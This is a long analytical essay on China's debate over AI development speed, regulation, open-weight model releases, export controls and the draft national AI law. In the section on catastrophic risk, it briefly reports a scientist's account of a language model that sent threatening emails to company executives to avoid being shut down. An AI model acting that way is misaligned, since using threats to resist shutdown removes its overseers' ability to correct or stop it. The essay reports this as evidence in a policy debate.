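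The economic argument for faster development starts from China's shortage of other sources of growth. China's leaders want the economy to grow by an average of at least 4.5% a year through 2035, according to Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*. The country can no longer count on a housing boom, and its population is ageing. More of the growth therefore has to come from total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Xi calls the technologies and industries that are supposed to raise it "new productive forces" (新质生产力).

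*Chinese Assessments of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Beijing sees AI's greatest promise in upgrading manufacturing. Ji Mo, chief China economist at DBS Bank, argued in May 2025 that AI's contribution to output could "partially offset" problems such as an ageing population. Ji's claim is modest, and much easier to defend than the talk of a revolution in every industry. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) includes it in an account of the "accelerationist" advisers who promote AI as a source of growth.

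Several Chinese economists doubt even that. In July 2025 Wu Xiaoying of Peking University compared AI with the "Solow paradox", the economist Robert Solow's observation in the 1980s that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Wu sees heavy investment in AI but no improvement in productivity across the economy. Tencent's research institute has argued that investment accounts for much of the growth that people credit to AI. But American productivity picked up in the 1990s, so the comparison may justify patience as much as doubt.

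Jobs are a more difficult problem. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said in May 2025 that technological progress has no "trickle down effect" on employment. He pointed to industrial robots that have already displaced Chinese workers. An ageing country may well need machines to replace people who retire, but the machines may also replace people decades from retirement. The economic case for speed is incomplete without a plan for those workers, and Fu suspects that Xi's dislike of Western-style welfare will make such a plan harder to adopt.

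All these objections concern waste and unemployment. An economist who thinks AI is overrated and a scientist who thinks it could escape human control might both want China to spend less on it, but they would be making opposite predictions about what it can do.

### Rules, chips and the cost of compliance

Yin's essay warned against "suppressing innovation due to improper governance". Zhou Hongyi similarly asked regulators at a forum in Tianjin in May 2025 to leave enough room for innovation while keeping AI safe, according to Huanqiu's *2025上合组织论坛:周鸿祎提出“以模制模”应对AI安全挑战* (2025).

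Zhou favours some regulation. In March 2024 he told China Daily that he would use his seat on the national political advisory body to propose rules for AI security. At Tianjin he warned that manipulated AI agents could stop production lines or send important emails by mistake. He preferred to use specialised security models to protect other models. His company has trained one, so he would benefit from both fast adoption and fear of its consequences.

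The stronger version of this argument is that heavy rules would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones because the Chinese companies have less computing power to spare. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who spoke to Chinese developers at WAIC in July 2026, reports for the Asia Society that they find existing rules burdensome. Several told him that laboratories short of chips are more likely to cut corners on safety, since tests and training use the same chips.

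Loke replies that regulation has not stopped Chinese AI so far. China introduced interim rules for generative AI in 2023, and companies operating under them have since produced DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. This is good evidence that companies can keep developing AI under the present rules. It is weaker evidence about heavier rules, because regulators have concentrated on what chatbots may say. Testing a model for help with weapons or for loss of control is a different and possibly more expensive job. The shortage of chips could also be as good a reason to fund safety tests publicly as to have fewer of them.

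### Openness as a public good

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that China would "actively promote" open-source AI and share its advances, especially with developing countries. He said technological monopolies and blockades would make AI "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises", the news site Space War reported.

In January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, described how users' needs had shaped the models, in remarks published in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). His team released a model with only 1.8 billion parameters because many graduate students could not afford to experiment on a larger one. It added Korean after Korean developers complained that Qwen did not understand the language, and Urdu after requests from Pakistan. Qwen3 supports 119 languages and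 dialects.

Open models can also help defenders. Loke describes a cyber incident involving OpenAI that the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026. Defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after an American proprietary model refused to help. Because anyone can run an open model privately, defenders can use one when a company's safeguards fail to distinguish them from attackers, but attackers can use it too.

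CAICT objected in a 2025 report, which Ding translated, that open-source ecosystems lower the barrier to misuse. Its example was KawaiiGPT, a black-market hacking tool that spread on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2025 and could be installed in under five minutes. Ding adds that security analysts found such tools technically underwhelming, so KawaiiGPT shows that they are easy to get but not that they do great harm. More capable open models would strengthen CAICT's objection, and they are also at the centre of the Chinese dispute over whether to release weights at all.

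Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they publish their models' weights more for commercial reasons than political ones. He found that Chinese companies earn little at home from text-based AI and depend increasingly on customers abroad.

### Is catastrophe just speculation?

Zhou Hongyi has said that AI might one day control or enslave people, but that this is very unlikely and the danger is relatively distant. In an undated interview, uSMART's *人工智能革命才剛剛開始!周鴻禕聊AI*, he blamed films such as *The Terminator* for exaggerated fears of AI. He used a Chinese idiom to argue that stopping AI development because of these fears would be like refusing to eat for fear of choking.

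Andrew Yao thinks the evidence of danger no longer comes only from films. In June 2025 he spoke of "existential risks" from large language models and described a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to try to avoid being shut down. One example cannot show how likely a catastrophe is, but it does show that researchers can already study some of the behaviour people fear. Zhou's argument also depends on which remedy is proposed. A small probability of an enormous loss might not justify stopping all development, but it could easily justify less drastic tests and limits.

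The suspicion that safety talk serves foreign interests is usually milder than it sounds. Developers at WAIC in 2026 told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would give Chinese laboratories more access to chips. This is a complaint about American sincerity, and a country can be right about a danger and still use it to hold back a rival. A 2025 essay on national security, which AI Safety in China summarises, accuses advanced nations of maliciously blocking latecomers but also lists growing safety risks from AI.

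Nor is the concern purely foreign, since Yao and other Chinese scientists have signed the same warnings.

### If AGI is far away, build applications

Robin Li, chief executive of Baidu, said in November 2023 that repeatedly building foundation models was "a tremendous waste of social resources". A foundation model is a large general model on which developers build products. Li thought that a few would be enough and that China should put its effort into applications. Baidu sells access to such a model, so he had an interest in fewer competitors.

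A year later Zhou Hongyi described two routes for AI. One was to build ever larger models and explore what he called humanity's "stars and sea", and the other was to fit specialised models to particular industries and tasks. *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路* (Ren and Yang, 2024) reports that he recommended the second for China because the country was short of advanced chips and data.

Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the regulator, the CAC, has also expressed scepticism about language models. He said in April 2025 that people were overhyping large models and that a "significant gap" remained before they could serve as production tools. Fu presents such scepticism as the prevailing view among Chinese experts, but bases this on a survey from March 2023, before Chinese companies had released chatbots.

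Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, does not belong in this group, though he is sometimes considered for it. He doubts that language models will lead to AGI. VnExpress' *‘I have to do it’* reports that he compares today's models to a parrot, which can mimic speech, and AGI to a crow, which can work out how to solve a problem. According to *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), he argued in January 2025 that China should stop following the American emphasis on huge models and try several routes at once, including the study of human cognition and learning from small amounts of data.

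These are proposals for reaching AGI by a different method. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that Zhu, who is sceptical of language models, had told high-level state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. He is also worried about safety. AI Safety in China reported in January 2024 on a talk he gave to members of the national political advisory body. In it, he discussed whether people might lose control of AI and said he wanted to give AGI a value system, or "heart", rooted in traditional Chinese philosophy.

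The best reply to the argument for applications comes from people who build models. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads AI research at Tencent, asked an audience in January 2026 to imagine an employee with ten tasks a day. A strong model might complete eight or nine of them and a weaker one five or six. The employee would not know in advance which tasks the weaker model would fail, so someone would have to check them all. Business customers therefore want the strongest model they can get. Lin made a related point about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. He argued that "the model is the agent," so improving the model is nearly the same work as improving the product.

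Zhou's views have shifted with the technology. In April 2026 he said that agents could already do professional work as "digital experts" and predicted that China would have around ten billion of them within three to five years, according to Huanqiu's *周鸿祎谈AI风险* (2026). He still called security the key to using them. Even if AGI is distant, ten billion agents would create many opportunities for crime and accidents.

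### The founders who want AGI

Some founders have always believed that China should pursue AGI itself. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* notes that Liang Wenfeng's company, DeepSeek, aims to build AGI. Graylin reports that DeepSeek has no conventional business model and is now partly state-owned. It is working on models that handle images and sound as well as text, which it considers necessary for AGI.

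Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, has made the most openly accelerationist argument. On 10 January 2026 he spoke at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing that Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted. Most of the talk was technical, but he also described asking Kimi why people should keep developing AGI. He said that giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear should not stop progress. This is a good reason to want the benefits of AGI, but it doesn't address the possibility that a badly controlled AGI would destroy those benefits.

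Chinese founders can also sound more alike than they are when they use the word "AGI". Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* points out that companies often have no shared definition, so a founder's statement may be a personal view. Graylin found that laboratories generally mean AI "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A company could reach that goal without building the vastly superhuman system that alarms people like Huang Tiejun.

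### What the model builders said about the American lead

Leading Chinese developers also had a chance to discuss the gap with the United States in front of their peers at AGI-Next. ChinaTalk published an abridged translation of the event. The moderator asked the panel how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within three to five years. Yang gave a talk but did not join the panel.

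- **Lin Junyang (Alibaba)** put the chance at 20% and called that "already very optimistic". He estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power. American companies could spend much of theirs on research into the next generation of models, while serving existing customers used up most of Alibaba's.
- **Yao Shunyu (Tencent)** thought the chance was "quite high", because Chinese teams quickly reproduce and improve whatever others prove possible. But he said China needed its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, as well as better business customers and more researchers willing to try unproven ideas.
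- **Tang Jie (Zhipu)** gave no number. In an earlier talk he had warned that the gap "might still be widening", since China's success with open models could hide the strength of closed American ones. On the panel he was more hopeful about younger researchers, and said the government could help by giving them more time for real innovation.

Later measurements of released models do not support Tang's fear of a widening gap, although American companies may have stronger models that they have not released. The speakers' complaints are probably more informative than their forecasts. They wanted chips, paying customers and freedom to take research risks, and they did not name safety rules among their main obstacles. If regulation were holding these companies back badly, this would have been a natural place to say so, though criticizing the government in public is risky.

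Safety was not one of the panel's four topics either, but Zhang Bo raised it in his closing speech. He told company leaders that they could leave the question of conscious machines for later but had to think about alignment and governance now. He questioned whether machines should simply copy human values, since people can be greedy and deceptive. He said the most important thing to govern was the conduct of researchers and users.

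### Acceleration with the state's help

American "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, emerged online in 2022 among technology enthusiasts. Its supporters want markets and technology to advance with as little interference as possible, and many see government regulation as the main threat. Yang's remark about fear and progress is consistent with these views, but most Chinese arguments for faster development are not.

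Chinese supporters of acceleration expect the state to organise it. China Brief (2025), a journal of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, describes a "new national system" in which government bodies, elite laboratories and companies work towards shared goals. Local governments offer start-ups office space, computing power and access to city leaders, and often seek shares in return. Tang asked the government for a better research environment, while an e/acc supporter would more likely ask it not to interfere. Chinese officials also justify speed differently from e/acc supporters, by talking about ageing, health care and industrial strength. Their case therefore depends on results that the public can notice, and a serious accident or mass unemployment would count against it by its own standards.

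### AI Plus

The State Council turned much of this case into policy in August 2025, when it published its "AI Plus" plan to add AI to existing activities, from scientific research and industry to consumer services and public administration. The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* describes the plan's targets as AI reaching more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though the percentages refer more exactly to the spread of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. The plan also aims for China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

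These targets measure adoption, so a city could meet them with phone assistants that people rarely use. They do not measure whether productivity has risen or whether the systems are safe, and they do not set a date for AGI.

Foreign analysts disagree about whether AI Plus shows that China has chosen applications over AGI. China Brief argues that the two goals reinforce each other, because more capable models make AI useful in more places, and wide use creates commercial value and political support for further research. CSET also finds that China is pursuing both, and that it invests in several routes to AGI. Zhu's institute is evidence for this view. But a state can support AGI research without running a crash programme to build AGI first, and the plan's measurable commitments all concern the use of AI.

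Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned in 2025 that provinces were "blindly rushing" into AI and could end up with overcapacity and bad debts, as solar panel and electric car makers had. Officials responsible for AI Plus have also warned against "disorderly competition". Yin Hejun nevertheless promised in October 2025 that the government would strengthen AI development under the national plan for 2026 to 2030, through more central planning and "systematic deployment" (Li, 2025, *China to strengthen the development of AI technologies*).

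## Are there really two camps, and where do they clash over policy?

China's elite is "split over artificial intelligence", according to The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024). The article reports that China has its own "doomers", who think AI could destroy humanity, and that their influence is growing. It presents this as a rebuttal to a common argument among Western supporters of faster development, who say they cannot slow down because Chinese rivals face no strong safeguards.

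The article illustrates the accelerationist side with Zhu Songchun's comparison of AGI to China's nuclear weapons programme and science minister Yin Hejun's slogan about development. It names Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi as doomers. Yao had said in July 2024 that AI posed a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. The article reports two signs of the doomers' influence. Party leaders had studied AI risks, and a state funding body had begun to pay for research on aligning AI with human values. Private companies had done less, though more of them had begun "paying lip service" to the risks.

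The Economist also describes a "turf war" between government bodies. The industry ministry had told researchers to test models for threats to humans, while the science ministry and the economic planners favoured speed. Most security officials thought that falling behind the United States was the bigger risk. This part of the account matters most for policy, because ministries write the rules. It is also the hardest to check, because the article names one minister, Yin, and nobody from the planning or security bodies. The industry ministry's apparent caution also had limits, as its own think tank, CAICT, later gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority.

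In November 2025, Fu divided the camps differently. Fu's accelerationists promote AI as an engine of growth, and most of the sceptics worry about hype, waste and jobs. Only a short part of Fu's account deals with safety, and some of that concerns data leaks and scams. The account is good evidence that Chinese experts criticise AI policy in public, but weak evidence that they are split over catastrophic risk.

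The New York Times emphasizes business competition more. Alibaba, ByteDance and the food delivery company Meituan constantly compete for users, most recently with AI applications. Many people in those companies may have no strong view about AGI.

### Seven people on three scales

If there were two camps, people's views of the danger would usually predict whether they wanted to slow down. The table shows both views for seven prominent figures, six of whom have already appeared. The seventh, Di Dongsheng, is a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing.

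| Person | How near is AGI, or the danger? | How bad could it be? | Should development slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Existing models already behave in alarming ways | Worse than nuclear or biological weapons | Yes, with a ban on superintelligence until it is safe |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Near enough to change priorities now | A threat to humanity's survival | Yes, even if another country catches up |
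| Huang Tiejun | About 20 years away, as of 2024 | Machines could escape control | No, build stronger defences |
| Gao Wen | Distant, as of 2024 | Catastrophic without countermeasures | Only for systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their goals |
| Zhu Songchun | Language models will not get there | People might lose control | No, make AGI a national project |
| Zhou Hongyi | The danger is relatively distant | AI might enslave people, but this is very unlikely | No |
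| Di Dongsheng | Expects America's "AI bubble" to burst | Unemployment, inequality and social conflict | Wants institutions that can adapt quickly |

Five of the seven think advanced AI could escape control or threaten humanity, but only Yao and Zhang Hongjiang clearly want to slow its development. Huang, Gao and Zhu accept the danger but want to go ahead with precautions. The cautious camp therefore has five members if it includes everyone who sees these dangers, but only two if it is limited to those who clearly want to slow down. Seven people are too few to show how common each view is, but they are enough to show that how much someone worries about AI and what they want to do about it are separate questions.

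Zhu can accurately be called an accelerationist or a sceptic, depending on the criteria used. The Economist counts him as an accelerationist because he wants a huge national effort to build AGI. Fu counts him as a sceptic because he called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance" and complained that the excitement over large models had pushed basic research aside.

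Di fits neither camp. His main concern is what AI will do to jobs and social order, according to the introduction to him in *China's AI Strategy*, a translation published by the newsletter Sinification. He thinks countries will need regulation from both above and below to manage the change. Xue Lan is also less of a pure doomer than The Economist's list suggests. In 2021 he complained that rigid staffing rules made it hard for universities to bring in people from industry to train AI engineers, which suggests he did not want less AI.

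Dividing the debate into two camps is most useful for the narrow question of whether to slow AI development. It explains policy disputes poorly because ministries, companies and jurists also have interests to protect.

### One formula for both sides

Opponents in this debate rarely have to contradict each other, because they can use the same official language. In 2014 Xi said that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development". China's rules for generative AI similarly commit the state to equal emphasis on development and security.

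A minister who wants growth can stress development, as Yin did in calling it the greatest security, while a jurist who wants the power to stop a dangerous project can stress security. Both remain loyal to the Party line. The Economist reported that in July 2024 the official responsible for writing a national AI law warned against giving priority to either safety or expediency. This was orthodox but too general to help anyone draft the law.

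Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar who edits a project on Chinese technology policy, sees the formula as a sign of unresolved tension. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government knows the two aims can conflict but insists on having both. The formula leaves open how much risk a given amount of growth is worth. Officials have to decide that when they write rules, so the rules are better evidence of how they weigh the two aims than the speeches are.

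### The national AI law

The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023. China already had rules for particular uses of AI, but no single law covered the whole field. Two groups of legal scholars soon wrote their own model laws, one led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other by Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law.

Neither text was a government bill. The full title of Zhou Hui's Model Law has always included the words "expert draft for suggestions", as Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. The draft came out of the academy's own research, and neither the legislature nor the State Council had asked for it.

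The two drafts would treat frontier developers differently. The Model Law would require a government permit for AI products and services on a "negative list", and only a filing for the rest. Zhang Linghan's draft would place extra duties, such as regular risk assessments, on "critical AI", which could include very large foundation models. With a permit system, officials could stop a product before anyone uses it, whereas risk assessments would leave more of that decision to the company, at least until something goes wrong.

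The government had planned to bring forward its own law in 2024, but the bill "quietly fell off" the agenda that year. The Economist blames the disagreements between ministries, but names no source. Concordia AI says more cautiously that later legislative plans were vaguer, which suggests that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not urgent. The accounts are compatible, since a bill that divides the ministries is easy to postpone.

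Zhou Hui tried to revive the idea in a long journal essay in late 2025. He called the existing rules fragmented and poorly coordinated, and rejected the view that China could develop AI first and regulate it later. His proposed law would cover AI systems from design to retirement. It would promote development, prevent risks, and stop AI from giving public bodies or private companies too much power. He thought the law would also help China influence global rules.

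In the same essay, Zhou Hui makes one of the strongest proposals in the Chinese debate, a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a specific high-risk technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou cites scientists who fear that superintelligence could threaten human survival. Unlike a general pause, the measure would let most AI work continue. It leaves open the difficult question of what evidence would be enough to trigger the power before an accident had happened.

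Zhou Hui admitted that China's jurists had reached no consensus on whether the country needed a comprehensive law. That disagreement probably delayed the law as much as any argument for faster AI development did. Delay also had relatively few drawbacks for the government, because the CAC could already make companies file their models before launch.

The AI law returned to the official agenda in 2026. In July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported that China intended to speed up work on AI legislation. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning agency, spoke about AI at a press conference on the new five-year plan. Caixin reported that China would accelerate a "basic, comprehensive" AI law and that the country still had no national law on AI. By then, Zhejiang University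 also had a draft.

AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that the law would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important applications of AI. Officials also plan safety standards that run from development to deployment, but the summary gives no date for them.

It is too early to call this a victory for the cautious camp. The announcement came from the economic planners, whom The Economist had placed among those favoring faster development, and a law about data and computing power could help developers get these resources as much as it restrains them. A better test of the cautious camp's success will be whether the law includes anything like Zhou Hui's safety valve.

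Three days after the press conference, the legislature's standing committee ended a session in Beijing at which it adopted laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities and revised the Water Law, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). It also ratified the agreement that sets up the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new international body in Shanghai. It passed no AI law, so the people in no hurry for one have prevailed so far. Trade secrecy had little to do with this outcome, and the safety argument was not strong enough to overcome the divisions.

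### Why China lets companies publish their best models

The dispute over open-weight models has moved faster. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. The Chinese state has mostly encouraged open release despite these risks.

The main reason is a shortage of chips. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Tests of released models suggest a gap of only four to seven months, but the shortage itself is not in doubt. Open weights ease the shortage because foreign users can run the models on their own hardware, developers around the world improve them, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model whose weights they can study.

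There is also a security argument for openness. A government office, bank or army unit that has a model's weights can run it offline, test it on classified data and keep using it if the supplier cuts off service. At a court roundtable in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty", but also acknowledged the worry about losing control of published files.

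Others hope open models will give China influence abroad. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries which adopt Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 100,000 derivatives on the platform Hugging Face. But this effect is easy to overrate, since developers who modify Qwen can also change how it behaves.

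Companies also have commercial reasons to release their models openly. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed course after DeepSeek's success with R1. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". An API, or application programming interface, lets customers use a model over the internet without having its weights.

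Chinese companies differ on whether to publish their models' weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which engineers wanted to publish weights in full and managers gave higher priority to income from the API. Alibaba later kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, then published weights again with Qwen 3.8. Webster thinks Alibaba probably closed the earlier model for business reasons, since it also sells cloud computing. A Chinese company's decision to keep a model closed therefore does not by itself show concern about safety.

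### From the July talks to the October draft

Officials began to discuss limits on foreign access to China's AI models in June 2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks led by the Ministry of Commerce, with the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The talks covered the most advanced models, even unreleased ones, and officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, adds that chip companies took part.

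Public events in July pointed towards openness instead. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. The next day Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China reported, though he also warned about AI in the same speech. Moonshot published Kimi K3's full weights on 27 July, a day early.

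The talks were private, so the best guide to the companies' objections is what their staff said elsewhere. Chinese developers at the conference had already complained that existing rules were a burden. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run the biggest models at a dangerous scale and the United States already has better models. This argument is reasonable for today's largest models but weaker as a permanent rule, because chips improve and a well-funded criminal group needs far less computing power than a country.

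Legal scholars offered a compromise, "tiered governance", which would match the restrictions to the danger. Chen Bing of Nankai University set out three tiers at the May roundtable:

- **Basic and general-purpose technology.** Companies would file it with regulators and could then publish it.
- **Strategic and frontier technology.** It would face export controls and a security assessment.
- **Core national security technology.** Companies would normally keep it closed, or open it only within a tightly controlled group.

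Huang Li, another scholar, proposed a more specific test, which would bar developers from publishing weights that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or parameters that would help someone find weaknesses in computer systems. Huang's version is closer to what safety researchers want because it is based on what a model can do. Chen's tiers depend more on a technology's importance to the state, and a model can be strategically valuable without being especially dangerous.

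By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the reasoning behind the tiers to the public, though the tiers were still only a proposal.

The formal draft came on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and require a licence for the other 26. The banned group includes AI that generates and alters malicious code. It also includes the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities would need a licence.

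The treatment of models depends heavily on how they leave the country. The commerce ministry's published answers to reporters set out the main cases:

| What a company does | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model abroad through an API, website or app | No export control |
| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | Near-automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Near-automatic licence possible |
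| Installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Export licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | No export control |

The ministry said that it had consulted the main companies in advance and that the great majority of AI technology would remain free to export. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get easier terms. The public had until 15 November to comment, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), but a registration requirement took effect at once. Until the final list is in force, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies and judge for themselves whether the requirement applies.

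DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, soon completed that process. On 22 October a CCTV-affiliated account announced that both had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Both companies' models were presumably meant to reassure foreign customers as much as to test the procedure. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke similarly judged in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply, though it was not doing so.

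### What decided the open-weight dispute

The supporters of openness have won most of what they wanted. Companies can still publish weights, and the controls do not cover APIs, the cheapest way to reach foreign customers. The draft resembles tiered governance because it combines free export, licences and bans, but it lacks the part of Chen's middle tier that matters most for frontier safety, a security assessment before publication. A near-automatic licence gives the state a record of what leaves the country without showing whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

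The state gains a legal procedure that it can tighten later. The ministry has said it will keep adjusting the list, but so far it has mainly talked about removing outdated technologies.

Three motives of unequal weight are visible in the draft. The ban on malicious code tools is a real security measure, which the ministry justified as necessary to protect infrastructure and keep AI under human control. Protecting valuable technology explains more of the list. The draft also restricts methods for making polysilicon, a material for solar panels, on production lines above a certain capacity. The ministry cites military uses of solar technology, but analysts quoted in Global Times speak openly of "preventing the outflow of core technologies".

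Commercial advantage best explains the exemptions. If misuse were the main concern, it would be odd to make open publication almost automatic while requiring a licence to install the same model for a single foreign customer, whose identity the supplier at least knows. The safety case for exempting APIs is better, because a company can watch for abuse and cut off a user. Still, the pattern suits a government that wants foreign users for Chinese models without giving away the most valuable know-how behind them.

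Webster had warned in August against predicting a crackdown. He compared foreign speculation about one to the old question of when China would become a democracy, which reflected American expectations more than Chinese politics. The October draft supports his view so far, since it adds oversight without stopping open releases. But he didn't rule out a change, and considered four possible causes.

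The first is a threat to Party rule from dissidents with powerful models. Webster thinks this is unlikely because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. A serious cyber threat is more plausible. Anthropic's Mythos model, which found longstanding weaknesses in widely used software, worried officials in both Beijing and Washington, and the October draft explicitly covers malicious code. But Webster notes that an attacker also needs skill and computing power, so officials are unlikely to settle the matter on a single test score.

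A laboratory demonstration that a model could help to create a new pathogen might have more effect on China's leaders. Even then, they could order developers to remove dangerous information from training data or strengthen refusals, and still let them release the weights. Those measures might not work on a model that anyone can modify. Companies might also decide to hold back a model themselves, so Zhipu's delayed release of GLM-5.3 is worth watching.

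Several Chinese experts also told Webster that, because China trails the United States, any unexpected disaster caused by advanced AI will probably happen to the Americans first. That would give Beijing time to block the next open release. This is a sensible reason to wait, provided that American companies disclose what went wrong and Chinese officials act within a few months. But waiting does not protect against a danger that appears only after a model's weights are public.

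## Which side has the leadership taken?

On 14 September 2026, two arms of the Chinese state spoke publicly about dangerous AI. In the city of Jinan, the standards committee TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Its drafters warn in the foreword that AI has begun to improve itself, and that it might develop at a speed or in a direction that people can neither foresee nor control. On the same day the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, attacked an essay on AI risk by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, calls this a "sharp rebuke". The ministry dismissed American proposals for a slowdown as "fearmongering", according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

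The two statements are more compatible than they seem, because China's leaders have accepted much of what the cautious scientists say about the danger, including loss of control, but not that China should slow down because of it. They are least willing to slow down at the suggestion of an American executive whose essay described a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. They reached this position over about two years, and most of the texts that record it impose no legal duty on AI developers.

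### The plenum and the Politburo

The Third Plenum's July 2024 call for oversight of AI *anquan* carries more political authority than anything TC260 writes. A plenum decision is an instruction to the Party and the government, and this one set a 2029 deadline for its reforms. But it places no requirements on companies. It also didn't specify the kind of oversight, so ministries could respond with a strict law or voluntary standards.

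The leaders then began to discuss AI risk more often. In January 2025, according to AI Safety in China, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven most senior officials in China, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained competition in AI. On 25 April the Politburo held a study session on AI, where Zheng Nanning briefed the members and Xi spoke. Most of Xi's remarks were about self-reliance in chips and software and wider use of AI. He also said that AI brought risks China had never faced, and called for faster work on laws and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers early and respond to emergencies.

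TC260 followed up on part of this within five months. On 22 September 2025 it published guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, according to Concordia AI. These are practice guidelines, which companies can use to prepare for an emergency but are not required to follow.

That November, a central government white paper on arms control described the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, as "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI thinks this was the first policy document issued directly by the central government to give that warning. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber threats do not mention AI. China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the international chemical weapons watchdog, so officials may have singled out chemicals to draw attention to that work,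 not because they thought the other dangers were smaller.

### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi's speech to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026 (Xi 2026, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*) is the fullest statement of the leadership's position. He gave other countries four pieces of advice. The first was to encourage open source and use AI to drive growth. The second was to take AI's risks seriously and keep it "always under human control". The third and fourth concerned cultural diversity and global governance.

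Near the end of the speech, Xi returned to the danger, saying that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. The Chinese word he used, *shikong* (失控), is less ambiguous than the old slogan "safe, reliable and controllable". He treated the deliberate misuse of AI as a separate problem. He did not describe how people might lose control, though, so the speech is weak evidence about which scenario worries him.

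In the same passage on risk, Xi said countries should oppose stretching "national security" to cover more and more of AI, and putting one country's security above another's. He presumably had American chip restrictions in mind. At home, he wanted AI to run both fast and steadily, like the "thousand-*li* horse" of Chinese legend.

Xi's specific promises were all about spreading AI to other countries. Over five years China would offer 5,000 training places to people from developing countries, build cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union, and help 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system. Cheung and Wang report that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi called a milestone, began with 29 founding members. The speech did not commit China to testing its most capable models or holding back a dangerous one.

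Xi also did not say what should happen when openness and control conflict, as they would if someone published the weights of a dangerous model. Officials' decisions so far are a better guide. Webster infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not regard any of them as an unacceptable risk.

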